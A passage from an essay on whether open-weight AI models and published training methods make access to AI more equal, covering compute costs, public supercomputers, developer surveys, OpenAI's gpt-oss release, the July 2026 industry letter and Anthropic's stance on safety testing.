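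These were successes, however, and a lab also pays for its failures. A small group may also be unable to tell the successes from the failures. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a method saves only about 10% of the compute in a training run of 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A test at the smaller scale costs under $150, and one at full scale costs $14 million.

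China offers a rough test of how far chips alone decide which labs lead. Its companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. If one Chinese lab could use a fifth of that, OpenAI would have had 10 to 15 times as much. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the Chinese lab would have had as much as OpenAI did 20 to 23 months earlier, but the best Chinese models trail by a few months. Smuggled chips, which the 5% leaves out, chips rented abroad and distillation may account for some of the difference. Published and rediscovered methods probably account for a good part of the rest.

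This complicates Scott Alexander's reason for worrying less about open models, which is that most people can't improve on them. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that when he first objected to OpenAI's openness, "we didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". He is right that a leak wouldn't turn a person with a laptop into a rival of Google. But the need for hardware gives some protection against careless developers only as long as training takes many chips. If methods keep cutting the cost of training as fast as Kaplan and MIRI suggest, a leaked recipe could let many developers with $100 million each compete, which is closer to what Alexander feared in 2015.

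### Public computing power

If chips are the bottleneck, giving people access to them might put competitors on a more equal footing. Several governments do this, and what their programmes can achieve depends on their size. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each about as powerful as an H100. OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute at the end of that year.

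Isambard-AI would need almost a year and a half for a run of 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing else. If 100 research groups shared it equally, each would have 54 chips and would need nearly 150 years for the same run. But each group could train the seven-billion-parameter model from the table in about six weeks, or do the computing behind FlashAttention in eight hours. A programme of this size can therefore help universities rejoin the search for new methods and study open models closely, but it wouldn't bring them anywhere near the frontier.

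A government that wanted a frontier model would have to concentrate its chips on one project. About 8,000 H100s running all year provide 10^26 operations. With 12,000 more for experiments, the chips would cost about $350 million a year at the same rental price, which many countries could afford. BLOOM is a modest precedent, since the volunteers trained it on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state. Widder and colleagues call Jean Zay an exception, because public programmes generally rent from the big cloud companies. When they do, money meant to help universities catch up goes to the firms that are already ahead.

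A public project would also depend on others to publish their methods. With 12,000 chips for experiments, it could not repeat the research that OpenAI or Anthropic does with hundreds of thousands.

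## What the release of model weights has equalised

Releasing weights affects equality differently from publishing a method, because an organisation that can't afford to train a strong model can download one. If the lab in the toy model releases its weights, the small group can use a model as good as the lab's, while the giant gains almost nothing because it already has a better one. The giant's lead over the small group, measured by the models they can use, falls from 100 times to 12.9 times.

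However, the small group needs enough hardware to run the lab's model, and it gets no better at building its own. The lab also gives up its lead over the small group, so a company whose business depends on such a lead has a strong reason to keep its weights private. In 2025 and 2026, several companies nevertheless released models close to the best available, and these releases provide some evidence about who gains.

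### What a downloader gets

Nobody can take away a model that a user has already downloaded, but users can lose access to a hosted one. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality. Anthropic had no practical way to apply the rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web.

The company that hosts a model also decides which questions it will answer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the records of the attack. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and thinks they could one day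 separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". Relational egalitarians are concerned with this kind of dependence, which cutting the price of a hosted model would not address.

Small models can also work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone.

People who download a model's weights usually don't get what they would need to build the next model. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Better data has cut the cost of training so much that a company that releases its weights but hides its data withholds a large part of what a competitor would want. Companies could release their data too. Mozilla mentions a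 Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

The other limit is hardware, mainly memory. Many open-weight models use only part of their network for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, which greatly reduces the computation. All 117 billion still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

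| Model | Memory needed | Hardware | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 GB | A good laptop | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80 GB | One data-centre chip | $17,500 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 18 such chips | $315,000 |

The rents assume $2 per chip-hour, as in the training costs above. The estimate for K3 assumes four bits per weight, close to what the gpt-oss models use. It covers only the weights, so a real service would need more chips. A medium-sized company could afford to run K3, but hardly any individual could. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the highest score on a general index of model ability, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. People with the least hardware can download all the released models but run only the weaker ones.

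### Who uses open-weight models

In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Those three groups add up to 100%, so the percentages must leave out developers who use neither. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it has a reason to emphasise how popular open models are, but it also published figures that don't help its case.

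In a Mozilla survey, 27% of the 1,411 developers who answered a question about obstacles named high infrastructure or computing costs. That was the most common answer, slightly ahead of security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%). Developers in poorer regions named cost about as often as those in North America, with 28% doing so in South Asia and South America and 26% in North America. This is some evidence against the idea that chips alone decide who can use AI. But the survey covered people who already develop software, so it probably missed those who could never afford the hardware.

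Companies put open models into regular use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools rather than of capability or money, partly because the rate for open models was no higher in larger companies. Organisations with few engineers may therefore struggle with a free model even when they can pay for the chips.

In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and Mozilla ranked the models by the amount of text they processed. The ranking leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it greatly understates the use of closed models. It is better evidence of what developers choose when they can switch easily.

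OpenRouter's customers also use these models through hosted access. They can benefit from the open weights without downloading them, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price. When DeepSeek raised its list price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August, customers who objected could look for another company that ran the same weights more cheaply. GPT-4o's users did not have that option when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

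### OpenAI's partial return

After GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released no language model weights for more than five years. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. He also acknowledged that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*. At the end of March he announced an open model.

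The industry insiders whom Goldman interviewed mostly gave commercial reasons for the release. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks thought that the money was moving from models to the applications built on them, and that OpenAI wanted to reach customers who would not use its hosted service. A bank, for example, may refuse to let its data leave its own computers. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, similarly said that customers wanted to train models further for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

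Altman wanted to release a model in 2022 that was about as capable as GPT-3 and could run on consumer hardware, partly to make it harder for new projects to raise money, according to the email that Willison (2026) reproduces. A free model at that level would have hurt start-ups trying to sell something similar without competing with OpenAI's better models.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in the two sizes shown in the table. On reasoning tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, a hosted model that OpenAI was selling. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, wrote that the company was keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret. OpenAI withheld the training data and much of the method, and it did not release the weights of GPT-5, a stronger model it launched that month. Rao had predicted this in the spring, reasoning that OpenAI could not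 afford to give away a model that competed with the ones it sold.

OpenAI said in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that it wanted AI "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few". It also wanted other countries to build on American models, which it called a form of soft power, and expected open weights to attract governments that might otherwise choose Chinese models. Equality among users and American influence were both reasons to release the weights, so the release isn't good evidence of which mattered more to OpenAI.

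The release weakens one of OpenAI's old reasons for secrecy. In 2020 it said that few besides large companies could have run GPT-3, but five years later it was giving away a much better model that ran on a laptop.

OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence that lets anyone, including its richest competitors, use and alter the models. Altman had mocked the limit of 700 million monthly users in Meta's licence as "silly". A lab determined to exclude the largest firms would have wanted a similar limit, but it would have achieved little here because Google already had better models than gpt-oss.

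Before the release, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the larger model by training a copy on specialised biology and cybersecurity data until it no longer refused requests. The altered copy did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high capability. If the company applies the same test to later models, it will have a safety reason to withhold any that reach that level, and these will tend to be the strongest. The models OpenAI introduced between September and November 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, were hosted products, and it does not appear to have released an open-weight successor to gpt-oss by the end of that period.

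### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. K3 rivalled the best American models, and the announcement unsettled investors and officials in Washington, as Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Within a week the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, which Moonshot denied, and the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions.

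On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They also said competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". On safety, they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to compute and to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

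Nvidia's original copy has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Dell, Hugging Face, Mozilla and several investors. By early August there were 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Amazon and the chipmakers AMD and Intel were among those that signed later.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter the weekend after it was published. OpenAI's absence from the original list led to headlines such as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026). The letter doesn't commit anyone to release anything, so OpenAI gave up little by signing. It also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, which is awkward for OpenAI because it had accused DeepSeek of distillation in February. But the letter distinguishes ordinary distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", so OpenAI could sign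 it and still accuse Moonshot two months later.

### Why sellers of chips want models to be free

In an invented example, a group of hospitals spends $100,000 a month on a closed model, of which half pays for computing and half goes to the lab for its research and profit. If the hospitals switch to a free model of similar quality and keep the same budget, they can spend all of it on computing, and whoever sells or rents out the chips earns twice as much from the hospitals. In practice the hospitals would probably keep part of the saving, but the lower price would also bring in customers who could not afford AI before.

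Teece's theory predicts this. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls the strategy commoditising a complement and gives the example of Linux, a free operating system. Linux became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made their money from data, distribution and applications rather than from the operating system.

Before launching gpt-oss, OpenAI likewise worked with the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon, and with the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Groq and Cerebras, so that the models would run well on their hardware.

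Nvidia has a further reason to want many companies training and running models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that when the work is spread among many companies, none is strong enough to develop its own chips the way Google has. Nvidia therefore profits from fairly even competition among its customers, although that competition leaves its own position unchanged. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, admits that he has an interest too, because academic research, including his own, depends on open models.

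So the claim that openness serves large firms is partly true. The companies that own most of the world's AI chips can expect to earn more when good models are free, and probably earn far more in total than any start-up that downloads one. But the argument for secrecy depends on dominant firms turning what a lab publishes into more capability than others can. When a customer runs K3 on Amazon's machines, Amazon earns rent but doesn't get a stronger model than the customer has. It also can't decide what the customer's copy will answer, although it can stop hosting that copy.

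Cloud companies can spend the extra income from released weights on chips and research, which may improve their own AI. That effect is slower and less certain than copying a method, and the same release takes income from the labs that sell closed models. Google both rents out chips and sells its own models, so its overall gain is unclear. OpenAI's founders feared that one company would control advanced AI, and free weights make such control harder even where they make cloud companies richer. Someone who cares mainly about equal incomes has more reason to object to releasing the weights, though keeping them secret would leave much of that money with the labs.

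K3 is evidence that a poorer company can make better use of published research than a richer one. Its attention mechanism, which relates different parts of a text to each other, builds on ideas developed largely by academics. Interconnects traces a close relative of the mechanism to a paper from late 2024. Moonshot reported that the mechanism and other improvements, including better data, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. Google could read the same papers, yet in July 2026 Interconnects ranked Moonshot third among the developers of the best models and Google DeepMind seventh. Moonshot had far less money than Google, though it is not a small group with ten chips.

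### Whether free models slow the frontier

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post about K3. Interconnects, which quotes him, explains that a free model nearly as good as the best closed ones forces closed labs to accept lower margins. The labs then have less profit to invest in the next model, and investors, expecting smaller profits, give them less money.

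Whether a lab profits from a model can depend on how soon a free model matches it. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month until a free model matches it, after which it earns nothing. If that takes nine months, the lab earns $2.7 billion and makes a profit. If it takes four months, the lab earns $1.2 billion and loses money. These figures are invented, and revenue would not fall to nothing so suddenly, but Interconnects thought K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

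According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Ball also warned on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He called this "a dystopian hellscape". His reasoning seems to be that if no company can profit from training a frontier model, only governments will pay for one.

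Stout answers that private companies supply many things that are free to everyone, such as open-source software. He adds that Ball can't claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to reach it. But a model can be very valuable and still not pay for itself in four months. The comparison with software is also weaker than it looks because, as Artzi notes, programmers contribute mainly their own labour, whereas somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model.

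Interconnects, which signed the July letter and so isn't neutral, accepts that open weights slow progress at the frontier. It welcomes this because AI spreads faster through the economy and power is less concentrated in a few labs. It still prefers the best closed models to stay several months ahead, as a buffer against dangerous capabilities. It doubts that lost profits will keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

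If the aim is equality, releasing weights for free is a better way to hold back the leaders than withholding a method. In the toy model, secrecy gave the small group nothing it would not otherwise have had. Releasing weights also reduces what the leaders can earn, but it gives everyone else a cheaper model, so the levelling-down objection is much weaker.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls it the most prominent holdout. Some people accused the company of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its own closed ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He called open-weight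 models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei disagreed with the signatories about safety. They think broad access to capable models helps defenders, while he thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers. In biology, for instance, an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defenders would need years to produce and distribute protection. A developer who discovered this danger after releasing a model's weights couldn't withdraw them. Amodei wanted tests to settle the question before release, and proposed making them mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

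His other two proposals were to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation. Both would help Anthropic's business as well as national security as he sees it. But he also argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing against criminals or a hostile army. A company that cared only about market share would have had good reason to support that ban.

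The qualification about dangerous capabilities may matter more than the rest of the statement. Alexander reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, Amodei's public good would consist mainly of weaker models. People with modest hardware could keep most of what they use today, but nobody outside the closed labs would have a model near the frontier.

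### How long the supply will last

The best open-weight models come from a few companies that release them for business reasons and can stop. According to Interconnects, Chinese labs first released weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. Moonshot also had a more immediate reason to let others host its K3 model, because three days after announcing it the company ran short of compute and stopped taking new subscribers. These motives weaken once a lab is famous and has enough chips. OpenAI published freely while it was trying to attract staff and stopped when its models became valuable.

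In July 2026 Alibaba promised to release the weights of a new model with 2.4 trillion parameters, though it had previously offered its largest models only as a hosted service. Stout doubts that a lab that gives away its weights could later raise prices enough to recover the cost. That seems right for models already released, because competitors can host them. But a lab could still attract many customers with free models and then withhold the weights of the next one. Interconnects describes roughly this as China's plan to profit later, as it has done with cars and solar panels.

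Governments may end the supply of open models sooner. Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech in July. But according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models since June, in closed meetings that included Alibaba and ByteDance. Officials had decided nothing when Gradient Flow described the talks, and their options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. If labs needed official permission to publish a model, the supply would depend on the government's goodwill as well as their own.

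The United States has considered restricting the use of Chinese models. One idea in the White House was to let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Stout explains that the government would struggle to stop people downloading a free file, since American law protects the exchange of information, and that rules for companies providing a service would be more likely to survive in court. Such rules would affect people unequally, because a large company with its own servers could keep running K3, while a start-up that relied on a cloud company to host it would lose access. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. Alexander expects the government to impose one after the first serious disaster.

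Whatever governments do, people who have already downloaded a model can keep it. But if releases of open-weight models stopped, its value relative to newer models would fall quickly. Closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and the length closed models can handle doubles every five and a half months. If that rate continued, within a year they could handle tasks about eight times as long as open-weight models can. A hospital that uses an open model to sort its records might hardly notice, but a start-up competing with OpenAI's customers would soon have to become an OpenAI customer too.
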